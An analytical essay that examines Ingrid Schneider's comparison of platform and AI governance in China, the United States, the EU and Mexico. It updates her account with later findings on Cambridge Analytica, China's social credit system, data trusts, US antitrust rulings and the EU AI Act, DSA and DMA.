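# Ingrid Schneider's comparison of how China, the United States, Europe and emerging powers govern platforms and AI

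## What did Schneider compare, and what does democracy require of platforms?

Ingrid Schneider is a political scientist who studies how states regulate digital platforms, data and artificial intelligence (AI). She has been a professor of political science at the University of Hamburg since 2014 and a professor in its Department of Informatics since 2022, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Ingrid Schneider* page. Her earlier books were about medical research and the European patent system. Since 2020 she has held visiting posts in Mexico, Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia.

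*Democratic Governance of Digital Platforms and Artificial Intelligence* (Schneider, 2020), published in JeDEM, a peer-reviewed journal on electronic democracy, compares China, the United States, the European Union and Mexico. A digital platform is an online infrastructure that connects two or more groups, such as users and advertisers, under rules its owner sets. Schneider aims to identify which governance models have emerged, meaning the typical mix of laws, policies and state-company relations by which a country steers digital technology. She also asks the normative question of whether and how democracies can bring the companies that own the platforms under control.

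Schneider compared China, the United States, the EU and Mexico to show that more than two arrangements exist, at a time when most accounts of the digital economy described a contest between Washington and Beijing. She called China's arrangement authoritarian, the American one libertarian, the EU's regulatory and Mexico's hybrid. She worked from literature and documents, and for Mexico also from interviews conducted there. The four country chapters do not follow a common template. The Chinese one is mostly about state surveillance, the American one about the size of companies, and the European one about laws. This makes each portrait vivid, but readers cannot compare, say, competition law across all four.

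Schneider takes her figures from a 2019 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The United States and China accounted for 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, Europe for 4 per cent, and Africa and Latin America together for 1 per cent. Seven companies (Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba) made up two thirds of the total. Google handled about 90 per cent of internet searches, and Facebook was the leading social network in more than 90 per cent of the world's economies. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not where its users live, so the 4 per cent understates Europe's importance as a market.

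### How a platform gains power

Schneider explains this concentration using Nick Srnicek's book *Platform Capitalism* (2017), which lists what platforms have in common. A platform first provides an infrastructure where different groups can meet, such as people who search and businesses that advertise. Network effects then make the service more valuable to each user as more people use it, which is why most people are on WhatsApp and few are on Signal or Threema, even if they would prefer the smaller service. Cross-subsidy speeds up the growth. One arm of the company gives a service away while another earns the money, usually from advertising, and users supply the data that make the advertising worth buying.

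The early leader's advantage over its rivals then grows, because more users leave more data, which allow finer profiles and better products. Switching also becomes harder as the company adds services that work together, since a user who leaves has to give up all of them at once. Schneider emphasizes most the last of Srnicek's features, the owner's power to write the rules. Whoever runs the platform decides which post appears at the top and which product comes first in a search. Someone who dislikes the rules can avoid them only by giving up a good part of ordinary social and economic life.

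Many users can draw on the same data without using them up, unlike oil, to which people often compare data. A platform's hold over data therefore comes from keeping others out, and a law could in principle change that. The article could have gone further by trying to establish which of the mechanisms matters most in a given market, because the remedies differ. Requiring platforms to share data does little against network effects, while requiring messaging services to work with one another does little about profiling.

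The same account now covers AI. Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2025) argue in their introduction to *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen*, which also contains a chapter by Schneider, that the big platform companies also dominate large language models. In their view, these companies have the money, the computing capacity and data nobody else can reach, so other developers must build on their systems. This describes Google well, but it fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they became leading AI developers without owning any of the older platforms, though both rely on large cloud companies for computing power.

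### The democratic standard

Schneider uses a definition of democracy by the American political scientist Larry Diamond to determine when economic power becomes a democratic problem. Diamond names four elements: free and fair elections through which citizens choose and replace the government; active participation by citizens in politics and civic life, with a lively public sphere and independent media; protection of everyone's human rights; and a rule of law under which powers are separate and the same laws apply to all.

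Diamond's elements concern the relation between citizens and the state. Schneider extends them to companies by drawing on the European understanding that basic rights also apply, at least indirectly, between private parties. "Indirectly" means that courts interpret contract law and other private law in light of basic rights; a user does not normally sue a company for breaking the constitution. The state must respect these rights itself and also protect citizens when a company threatens those rights, so on this view a government that leaves platforms alone is neglecting a duty.

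Much of the argument depends on that step, which Schneider acknowledges is a European one. American constitutional law mostly binds only the government, so an American defender of light regulation could accept all four of Diamond's elements and still deny that they apply to Facebook's terms of service. Schneider does not answer this objection.

In her conclusion she pairs each element with a threat. The illustrations come from elsewhere in the article.

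| Element of democracy | Threat that Schneider names | Illustration in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | Disinformation and manipulative use of social media | Cambridge Analytica; WhatsApp groups in Brazil |
| Participation of citizens | Social networks enable it but can distort it; quality media decline | Hate speech, filter bubbles |
| Human rights | Frequent intrusion on privacy and other rights | Profiles that raise insurance prices or cost people jobs |
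| Rule of law | Companies evade national law by "forum shopping", the search for the most lenient jurisdiction | Platforms that tell Mexican authorities their legal seat is abroad |

Diamond's four elements identify what is at stake, but they are incomplete as a yardstick. They don't specify how much disinformation makes an election unfair, or how to weigh a gain in participation against a loss of privacy, and Schneider does not score the four jurisdictions against them. The difficulty is clearest in China, which has no free national elections with or without platforms, so the first element cannot separate the platforms' effects from the regime's. The elements can also conflict, since a state that orders companies to delete false claims may protect an election while narrowing the public sphere.

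Schneider also cites a Pew Research Center survey of experts from early 2020, in which 49 per cent expected technology to weaken democracy by 2030, 33 per cent expected it to strengthen democracy and 18 per cent expected no significant change. These forecasts show how worried the experts were, but they do not fill the gap.

### Did Cambridge Analytica sway voters?

The main example for the first element is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Schneider writes that Donald Trump's advisers used such data in 2016, that it played a part in the Brexit vote, and that the firm "has influenced more than 100 elections in 30 countries". One source she cites for this passage is a 2018 article in the online magazine Quartz, which mapped the countries where the parent company, SCL, claimed to have worked. A firm that sells election campaigns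 has a reason to exaggerate its record, and working on a campaign does not mean that it changed the result.

Later findings went against the stronger claim. In October 2020, after the article was finished, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), wrote to a parliamentary committee with the final findings of an investigation it had begun in 2017. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had found nothing to change her earlier view that the two companies "were not involved in the EU referendum campaign" (quoted in City A.M., *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules*). IIC's *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) reports that their methods were mostly well-known processes using commonly available technology.

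That headline goes too far. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in EU referendum, finds ICO* reported that Denham also found "poor data practices" that would probably have led to further action if the firm had still been trading, and that the wider inquiry led to fines for Facebook and two pro-Brexit groups. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee complained that the letter answered a narrow set of questions and left out newer matters, including a report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African-Americans from voting.

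Whether targeting of this kind works at all is a separate matter. The political scientist Eitan Hersh told a US Senate committee that nobody had publicly produced evidence that the firm's profiling was effective, and that the idea of steering voters through personality scores derived from Facebook likes struck him as implausible; Tufts Now carried the testimony. Experiments point the same way:

- A review of 49 field experiments found that most paid persuasion in general elections, from television spots to door-knocking, has no discernible effect on voters' choice of candidate, according to The Nation's *What Netflix’s ‘Great Hack’ Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica*.
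- A Yale-led team studied an $8.9 million online campaign for Joe Biden and against Trump in 2020. The effect on voting was very small, as Young (2023), in *Mass political advertising campaigns on social media have little impact*, reported.
- David Rand of MIT and colleagues found that an advertisement tailored to one trait of its audience, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective at shifting support for a policy than the single best advertisement shown to everyone. Adding further traits brought nothing more, MIT News reported.

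Rand's result is the most interesting of these because it indicates that targeting by party label can work, and that adding an elaborate psychological profile doesn't help. None of this research rules out an effect in a very close race. It also concerns paid campaigning, so it has little bearing on the rumours Schneider describes in Brazil, which pass between acquaintances in private groups. Still, Cambridge Analytica is poor evidence that platforms decide elections. It is much better evidence for the third element, since the firm obtained and exploited personal data whether or not it changed any votes. Even so, Friedewald and colleagues wrote in 2025 that parties could easily use such profiles to manipulate elections.

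### Who should decide over data?

If control of data gives platforms some of their power, one remedy is to give that control to someone else. In Europe nobody can own data as such, and German civil law reserves ownership for physical things, so the dispute is about who may use data and who may exclude others from using it. In an essay for the German periodical APuZ (2019), Schneider distinguishes four answers.

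The computer scientist Jaron Lanier would treat data as a private good. Each time a company used someone's data, it would pay that person a tiny sum, at a price the person sets. Schneider finds this unworkable. Opening one website can create 50 to 100 connections to third parties, and the user would have to bargain with each of them from a weak position. The payments would also be small, because the value lies in the aggregated data. If Facebook and Google shared out their revenue, each Facebook user would get about eight euros a year and each Google user about 150, before deducting running costs. People short of money would be the most tempted to sell their privacy, and the payment system would have to track everybody.

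The writer Evgeny Morozov considers data a public good. He proposes that a national or European public fund hold them on behalf of all citizens. Towns could use anonymised data to plan bus services, and companies would pay a share of their profits for access. The fund would help small firms that cannot match the tech giants' data. But Morozov does not say whether citizens could refuse to contribute, and a state that holds everyone's data can also use them for surveillance.

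A third model draws on Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing how communities manage shared pastures and forests without privatising them or handing them to the state. People who provide data would form a community that sets its own rules and bargains as a group, somewhat as Wikipedia's contributors run a common resource. Ostrom's first condition for success is a clear boundary between members and outsiders, which data lack.

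The last model is trusteeship, in which an intermediary manages access to data on behalf of the people who provide it. Schneider takes it from David Winickoff, who designed a charitable trust for biobanks, which are collections of donated tissue and genetic data. Donors transfer their rights of control to the trust, which must keep and use the material in their interest, and advisory bodies give them a voice. For platforms, a trustee would decide on companies' requests for data according to each person's wishes. In *Data value and just distribution of benefits and risks*, Schneider describes software of this type, called personal information management systems, which would also demand access, correction or deletion on the user's behalf. Trusteeship would spare people hundreds of small decisions while still letting them withdraw.

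In 2019 Schneider thought none of the four models was ready for use. By 2023 she had moved towards trusteeship. Her chapter *Digital Sovereignty and Governance in the Data Economy* discusses it as a promising model, along with its pitfalls, and its subtitle recommends trusteeship in place of property rights on data. Her 2024 chapter *Data Stewardship by Data Trusts*, in *Global Communication Governance at the Crossroads* (Padovani, Wavre and colleagues, 2023), also has "promising" in its subtitle, but with a question mark.

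It is uncertain whether data trusts would work. Schneider asks who would guard the guardian, and how a trustee could stay independent of both the state and business over the long run. The legal form does not guarantee this independence, since designers can make a data trust "democratic, autocratic or plutocratic", according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts*. Data trusts have also been slow to develop in practice. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2021) noted that no approach had yet prevailed. The EU then passed the Data Governance Act, whose rules for data intermediaries applied from September 2023, but the think tank interface judged that the act gives trustees little room to establish themselves in the market.

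A more basic objection is that trusteeship places the burden of protection on individuals rather than the state. Pohle's lecture *Datenschutz* (2022), whose subtitle denies that data trustees can protect basic rights at all, contrasts a model based on the rule of law with a "neoliberal" one that makes individuals responsible. If the state owes citizens protection from companies, as Schneider holds, they should not need to find a good trustee to get it. She would probably agree in part, because her 2019 essay also calls for strong state regulation and better-funded consumer and data protection bodies.

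Individual consent has another limit, no matter who the trustee is. As Stevens points out in a presentation on data trustees, machine learning lets a company infer things about one person from what others have disclosed. Even if a trustee refuses every request for a member's data, the company can still estimate that member's health from the records of people who consented.

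## How does Schneider distinguish the Chinese model from the American one?

Schneider treats China and the United States as opposites, and much of the contrast concerns who ultimately controls data. In her account, the Chinese state can use whatever data the platforms collect, while in the United States the companies control the data and the government mostly leaves them alone, although its intelligence services tap the same data.

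### The two portraits of 2020

China has its own platforms for nearly every purpose. Schneider compares Alibaba to Amazon, Baidu to Google, and Tencent's messenger WeChat to WhatsApp. WeChat had more than a billion users, and it and Alibaba's payment service Alipay together had almost the whole mobile payment market. The state uses data from such companies to develop AI and has installed several hundred million surveillance cameras. Surveillance is most extensive in Xinjiang, where the authorities repress the Uighurs, a Muslim minority.

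Schneider's main evidence is the social credit system. She expected the government to introduce it nationwide in 2020 and to give every citizen a score based on tax payments, court judgments, traffic offences, care for elderly parents, shopping habits and online posts. Tencent and Alibaba would supply some of the data. Having friends with low scores would lower a person's own score, and a low score could keep someone from getting a loan, a flat or a job. She reports that by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million purchases of air tickets and 5.5 million purchases of high-speed rail tickets. She concludes that China aspires to total control, where citizens censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.

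The American model is libertarian in her account because the government hardly regulates platforms and welcomes the disruption they cause. She traces the companies' power to four sources:

- **Market value.** Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had each passed a trillion dollars. With Facebook, they made up almost a fifth of the S&P 500 share index.
- **Users.** Facebook had 2.9 billion monthly users, WhatsApp 1.6 billion and Instagram more than a billion. One company owned all three.
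- **Control of phone systems and search.** Google's Android and Apple's iOS ran almost 99 per cent of the world's smartphones. Google's hold on search was weaker at home, at 76 per cent of the American market, than in the EU.
- **Acquisitions.** Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, Google bought YouTube and the advertising firm DoubleClick, and Microsoft bought LinkedIn and Skype.

Market value partly results from the other three, since investors pay for the profits they expect from users and dominant products. It still belongs on the list because a company with expensive shares can buy its rivals more easily.

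Schneider also draws on the files that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013. They revealed that the National Security Agency intercepted platform data in bulk, and she writes that it used the data for economic espionage and diplomacy as well as against terrorism. So both states exploit what companies know about people, but they differ in how far people can challenge this. An American company can fight a demand for data in court, and American newspapers published Snowden's files. Schneider does not draw this distinction, but it follows from her democratic standard, which includes the rule of law and independent media.

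### Did China ever score all its citizens?

Schneider's account of social credit is out of date. In *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the German research institute MERICS, Brussee explains that no nationwide score exists. The system grew out of an interest in credit ratings like those of FICO in the United States and Schufa in Germany, and deals mainly with businesses. Some cities did try scoring individuals. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. State media criticised several of these pilots, and in 2019 the central authorities made clear that cities could not use scores to penalise people. Rongcheng then made its scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards.

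Schneider treats several separate arrangements as a single social credit system. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* distinguishes blacklists for serious legal violations, a government register of financial credit, commercial ratings by technology firms, and scoring schemes run by cities. A blacklist can bar someone from flying without any score, so the millions of refused tickets are not evidence that everyone is scored.

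Her claim that the platforms feed the system is also doubtful. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* reports that the private technology sector had no part in developing the official system, which it describes as the least digitised of China's surveillance projects and heavily dependent on human investigators. Sesame Credit, which rates customers partly on their payments, was Alibaba's own venture. The political scientist Genia Kostka said in The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023) that even local governments, which can get a great deal done, find it "almost impossible" to score their citizens individually.

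But some Chinese cities did score their residents. The Stanford brief summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a city of one million people, which they call Meritown. Its 2019 regulation gave every adult 1,000 points and set out 389 rules, 265 of them penalties. The highest-rated residents got a discount on heating, while the police monitored the lowest-rated. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Three hundred hours of volunteering could cancel out the penalty for abusing a family member. Much of the information came from public agencies, banks and neighbourhood staff. Meritown is an extreme case, though. About 19 of China's 330 or so cities had a scheme of this type, and the researchers chose the one that tracked the widest range of behaviour.

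This evidence contradicts Schneider's image of control through one system that watches and ranks everybody, though the label "authoritarian" still fits. Brussee points out that the authorities have covert tools for suppressing particular dissidents and therefore little need to grade a mostly obedient population. The repression in Xinjiang does not depend on a score either.

### What Schneider changed in 2025

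Schneider returned to the comparison in a chapter for the volume edited by Friedewald and colleagues. Her section on China no longer mentions social credit. She compares China and the United States on the same seven points, which removes much of the unevenness of her 2020 descriptions.

| Point of comparison | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | As little as possible, so that the industry can grow | Extensive state oversight in line with national priorities |
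| Innovation | Technological leadership comes before regulation | A means to economic growth, within political plans |
| Market | Market forces are expected to correct imbalances | The state intervenes and keeps companies in line |
| Economic development | Disruptive companies lead | The government steers the sector |
| Social control | Little direct control of platforms; lately "freedom of speech" for right-wing populists | Surveillance, censorship and propaganda |
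| Data | Mostly in private hands, with few rules like Europe's | Large-scale collection under state control |
| Global influence | Private companies with state support | Infrastructure exports, technical standards and expanding companies |

The American column mostly describes the traditional model, but Schneider also shows how far the US government has moved away from it. Joe Biden's government pursued antitrust cases, issued an executive order on AI and subsidised domestic chip production through the CHIPS Act. She calls this a paradigm shift from laissez-faire towards promoting national competitiveness and security. Donald Trump suspended much of Biden's regulation within weeks of returning to office in 2025, but the state and the industry moved closer together. Schneider cites Stargate, a plan to invest 500 billion dollars in AI infrastructure over four years, and the prominence of platform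 owners at Trump's inauguration. That January, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

Friedewald and colleagues describe the relationship between the platforms and the American government as a fragile symbiosis. "Libertarian" is an awkward name for this arrangement, and in 2020 Schneider had used close cooperation between state and platforms to characterise China.

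Schneider's account of China also became more complicated. The Communist Party promotes technology companies with subsidies, tax breaks and protection from foreign competitors, but stops them becoming strong enough to challenge its authority. She acknowledges that Chinese companies also owe their success to venture capital and market competition, and that China has data protection and competition rules similar to Europe's. She concludes that technological progress does not require political freedom, contrary to a common Western assumption. She leaves open whether the model can last, given China's property bubble and youth unemployment.

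### How much does the Chinese state control?

Alibaba's history shows how quickly political protection can end. In 2010 the company asked the governor of Zhejiang province for help against a plan to tax small traders on online platforms, and the national regulator dropped the plan (Ma 2024, *Digital legislation*). On 24 October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, accused China's state-owned banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and called for looser financial regulation. The authorities then halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in April 2021 fined Alibaba about 2.6 billion euros.

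Regulators then targeted other companies, including the ride-hailing company DiDi, whose app they removed from Chinese app stores shortly after it listed its shares in New York. DiDi lost 6.3 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2021. In *Dilemmas and Tradeoffs of Digital Governance Models*, van't Klooster and Hosli (2025) adopt Schneider's description of China as authoritarian and consider the crackdown political, because companies close to the government, such as Huawei, escaped it. Their claim that China was losing competitiveness in AI was wrong, as the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 showed.

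The crackdown supports Schneider's 2020 account of a Chinese state with few limits on its power, since the government stopped one of the world's largest share offerings within two weeks of a speech. But it weakens the idea that the platforms were simply the state's instruments, because the government would not then have needed to discipline them.

Not all of China's rules serve the Party's hold on power. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people rights to see and delete the data that companies hold about them, though state agencies keep wide powers of their own. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market* (2025), examined child protection and online content, and found that officials, companies and the public shape the rules together:

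- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to use customers' data to charge them unfairly different prices, a practice that had caused wide public anger. Companies must also register their algorithms, and the regulator publishes a shortened version that protects commercial secrets.
- China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, the first in the world specifically on that technology. The draft told providers to keep all users from becoming addicted; the final text covers only minors.
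- ByteDance limits verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and many parents welcomed the limit. Tencent and its competitor Kuaishou helped to draft a standard for children's apps.

Chen and Xu make a good case that fear for the regime's survival cannot explain a time limit for 12-year-olds. But their choice of cases favours that result, because vulgar videos and gaming do not threaten the Party. Chen and Xu concede that politically sensitive areas need separate study. The age checks also depend on a national identity system that the state can use for other purposes.

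*New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo about their book *Governing Digital China*. They call the Chinese system "popular corporatism" and compare it to a car that the government drives, with companies and citizens as passengers who influence the route. Government offices have become clients of the technology firms, whose knowledge of what people say online and how to reach them gives the firms bargaining power. Users also have some influence, because some leave when a platform becomes too restrictive, and companies sometimes respond. In a nationally representative survey conducted face to face before the pandemic, the average internet user wanted less censorship and took steps to protect personal data.

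Stockmann and Luo still describe China as a form of digital authoritarianism, but they dispute the idea that the state commands and companies obey. Users can push a platform to change, though they cannot vote out the government that sets the platform's limits. Stockmann sees less room for loosening under Xi Jinping than under his predecessor. Stockmann and Luo's evidence is hard to update because researchers can no longer ask political questions in Chinese surveys.

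### How libertarian is the United States?

In October 2020, the month of Jack Ma's speech, the US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and barred exclusive contracts, but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Another federal court found in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology.

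The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, two of Schneider's examples of companies gaining power through acquisitions. Meta won in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube.

The phrase "hardly any regulation" therefore understates how much American law constrains platforms. But the law acts slowly and case by case, after a company has become dominant, and a court can find a violation without breaking up the company. The cases also complicate Schneider's account of Trump's reversal. The suits over Google's search business and against Meta began in his first term, and the suit over Google's advertising technology began under Biden. All three continued in Trump's second term, when his Justice Department still asked for the sale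 of Chrome.

States have acted on AI where Congress has not. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. At the federal level, Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the libertarian position had become one side of a domestic dispute. Schneider's comparison does not allow for such a dispute because her American model consists almost entirely of federal policy and Silicon Valley.

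### Are the models converging?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a simpler classification in *Digital Empires* (2023), calling the American model market-driven, the Chinese state-driven and the European rights-driven. Schneider relied on Bradford's work in 2025, and their three main types correspond. But Bradford's labels all describe what drives policy, while Schneider's describe a political regime ("authoritarian"), an ideology ("libertarian") and a method ("regulatory"). However, Schneider's scheme includes a hybrid category for countries that combine models.

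Whether China and the United States appear to be growing alike depends on the labels used. American chip subsidies and state-backed AI infrastructure make the United States more state-driven in Bradford's sense, but not authoritarian in Schneider's sense as long as courts can rule against the government and voters can replace it.

The argument for convergence is that large platforms everywhere collect data without permission, squeeze out competitors and give delivery workers poor conditions, so lawmakers adopt similar remedies. China has introduced data protection and competition rules, and the United States has turned to industrial policy. Ma thinks these pressures may bring the models closer together, at least in the regulation of large platforms.

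Defenders of the types can reasonably reply that a model is a deliberate simplification, which picks out what is characteristic of a country and need not fit every law. But this reply can make a typology impossible to disprove. Ma's test is to look at cases where a country's aims conflict and see which one prevails. In China, national security takes precedence over economic interests, as Alibaba's case shows. In the United States, Ma argues, freedom comes first, and the freedom of companies usually beats that of citizens. When Virginia's motor vehicle department told Uber to stop operating illegally, the company gave its users the responsible official's contact details. Hundreds of them sent emails, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the company alone.

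Garcia Calvo, Kenney and Zysman (2024) argue in *Responding to platform firm power* that classifications centred on states, including Bradford's, give too little weight to domestic politics, the head start of American platforms and what companies do. The Uber case supports their argument, since the company mobilised its customers and changed the outcome. Stockmann and Luo's work on China also supports it, because firms there bargain too, though in private and with a government that can ruin them.

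Ma's test also has an exception in the United States. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Court accepted the government's national security argument over the free speech objections of TikTok and its users.

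## What is Europe's Third Way, and has it made companies answerable?

The Third Way is the European Union's claim to have a regulatory model distinct from those of the United States and China. In 2020 Schneider described it as self-assertion by a region that has few large platforms of its own and uses law to protect rights and the welfare state while it tries to catch up in technology. Schneider (2025), in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, adds that the EU wants individuals, rather than companies or the state, to control their own data.

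Europe's Third Way aims for digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or a person to make their own decisions about their data and technology. European politicians took up the idea because they felt dependent. In 2014 the French economy minister, Arnaud Montebourg, said that his country did not want to be "a digital colony of US Internet giants". Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel later adopted the term, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission added that European technology should consistently follow European values and fundamental rights.

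The two kinds of sovereignty can conflict. A law that keeps data inside a country strengthens the state, but it does little for a citizen whose own government wants to read that data. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025) describes how a vague idea held by a few policymakers and activists became a political slogan with global appeal. Digital sovereignty is harder to test than whether the EU can make a company account for its conduct and change that conduct when it breaks the law.

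### Data protection, tax and competition

Schneider's 2020 account covers four fields: data protection, tax, competition and AI ethics. Data protection is the most developed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as the person's informed consent. It must say what it does with the data, collect no more than it needs, use it only for the stated purpose and store it securely. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or to move it to another service. They can also ask a search engine to remove links to outdated or false information about them.

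The top fine is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. A hypothetical company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could be fined up to 4 billion, while one with a turnover of 100 million could be fined up to 20 million.

In 2020 Schneider was unsure whether any authority would impose a penalty on that scale. The largest fine she lists in 2025 is 1.2 billion euros against Meta, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1 per cent of Meta's turnover, well below the ceiling. Luxembourg fined Amazon 746 million euros, and Ireland fined TikTok 345 million.

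These fines came late. A company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters, and many chose Ireland, mostly for tax reasons. Schneider dates the Irish authority's first substantial fines to 2022 and 2023, although it had already fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. In her chapter for the volume edited by Friedewald and colleagues, she argues that large fines are not enough, and that the authorities will succeed only if they can push companies to adopt business models that comply with data protection law.

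The main tax case is Apple's. In 2016 the European Commission found that Ireland had given Apple an illegal subsidy through favourable tax rulings, and ordered Ireland to recover 13 billion euros. Schneider correctly reports that Apple's tax rate fell to 0.005 per cent in 2014, but her example of 500 euros on 100,000 is a hundred times too high. The correct figure is 5 euros on every 100,000 euros of profit, not revenue.

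Schneider lists three competition fines against Google. She gives the first as 2.24 billion euros, but it was 2.42 billion. The courts have since ruled on all four cases.

| Case | The Commission's decision | What the EU courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Irish tax | 2016: Ireland must recover €13 billion | The General Court annulled the order in 2020; the Court of Justice restored it in September 2024 |
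| Google Shopping: favouring its own price comparison service | 2017: €2.42 billion | The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024 |
| Google Android: using the phone system to shut out rivals | 2018: €4.34 billion | The General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion |
| Google AdSense: restricting rivals' search advertisements | 2019: €1.49 billion | The General Court annulled the fine in September 2024 |

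Google appealed again over Android, and in June 2025 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that it reject the appeal.

The Commission has therefore won its most important cases, but its victory over Apple only recovered an old subsidy and set no tax rate for the future. In 2023 the Commission lost a similar case over Amazon's taxes in Luxembourg. National taxes on digital companies have survived better than Schneider expected. She wrote that France had withdrawn its tax under American pressure, but France had only suspended collection and resumed it at the end of 2020. The global minimum tax, which she mentions as an initiative, became EU law, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main provisions.

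### From a White Paper to the AI Act

Schneider could say little about AI in 2020 because the EU had only a White Paper, which the Commission had published for consultation that February. She reported that the EU might ban or strictly control uses such as face recognition in public places and software that selects job applicants. She added that it remained to be seen whether "such noble principles on paper" would be put into practice. Her account predates ChatGPT and does not discuss general-purpose models.

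The White Paper mainly separated high-risk AI from the rest. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, which *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) analyses, turned this into a graded scheme. The final AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has four levels of risk, as Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, explains:

- **Unacceptable.** The Act bans these uses. They include social scoring, building face recognition databases by collecting pictures from the internet indiscriminately, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.
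- **High.** Software for hiring, grading exams or assessing credit falls here. Providers must control risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight.
- **Limited.** People must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label.
- **Minimal.** Spam filters and most other software have no new duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Hiring software, one of Schneider's two examples, ended up in the high-risk group. The other example is face recognition. The Act bars police from using it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an attack, and classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk.

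Catharina Rudschies and Schneider trace the bans to public pressure and earlier regulatory initiatives in *The Long and Winding Road to Bans for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Proposals to ban face recognition changed several times. A leaked draft of the White Paper included a possible ban of three to five years in public places, but the published version dropped it. In June 2021 Europe's data protection authorities called for a general ban, and two years later the European Parliament voted to prohibit all live use. National governments then won back the exceptions for the police. Briganti Dini, in *The EU’s Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, describes thousands of amendments and heavy corporate lobbying before Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024.

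The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Since that August, breaking them can bring fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the invented company could be fined up to 7 billion euros. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision highly fragmented, and AlgorithmWatch (2025), which campaigns on automated decisions, points out that the Act only partially prohibits some of the dangerous systems.

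The high-risk rules have a different weakness. Most providers assess their own compliance, and only biometric identification requires an outside body, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The supplier of hiring software, for example, largely decides whether its own product meets the fairness requirements that a parliament set. The same study describes the Act as the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The EU AI Act and the Normative Challenge to Regulate Emerging Technologies* adds that private standards organisations settle many important questions without effective public oversight.

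Friedewald and colleagues raise the more general problem that neither the GDPR, which regulates each use of data, nor the AI Act, which regulates each product, deals directly with the power a company gains from running infrastructure that everyone depends on. Two other laws come closer to doing so.

### Have the DSA and DMA changed what companies do?

The Google Shopping case took almost 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to avoid such delays. The Commission designates companies that control access to many customers as "gatekeepers", and they must follow a list of rules from the start, without the Commission first having to prove an abuse. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, for example to elections or children.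 Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover under the DMA, or 20 per cent for repeat offenders, and 6 per cent under the DSA.

In April 2025 the Commission imposed the first DMA fines. Apple had to pay 500 million euros for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or accept personalised advertising. Each fine was about 0.15 per cent of the company's annual turnover, which would hardly deter either of them.

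However, Meta also agreed in December 2025 to offer European users a free version with ads that are less personalised, starting in January 2026. This is the type of result Schneider asks for, since it affects how Meta earns money. It also shows that the size of a fine is a poor measure of enforcement, because the Commission can add daily penalties if a company does not comply. Whether the change protects users depends on how many choose the new version and how Meta presents the choice.

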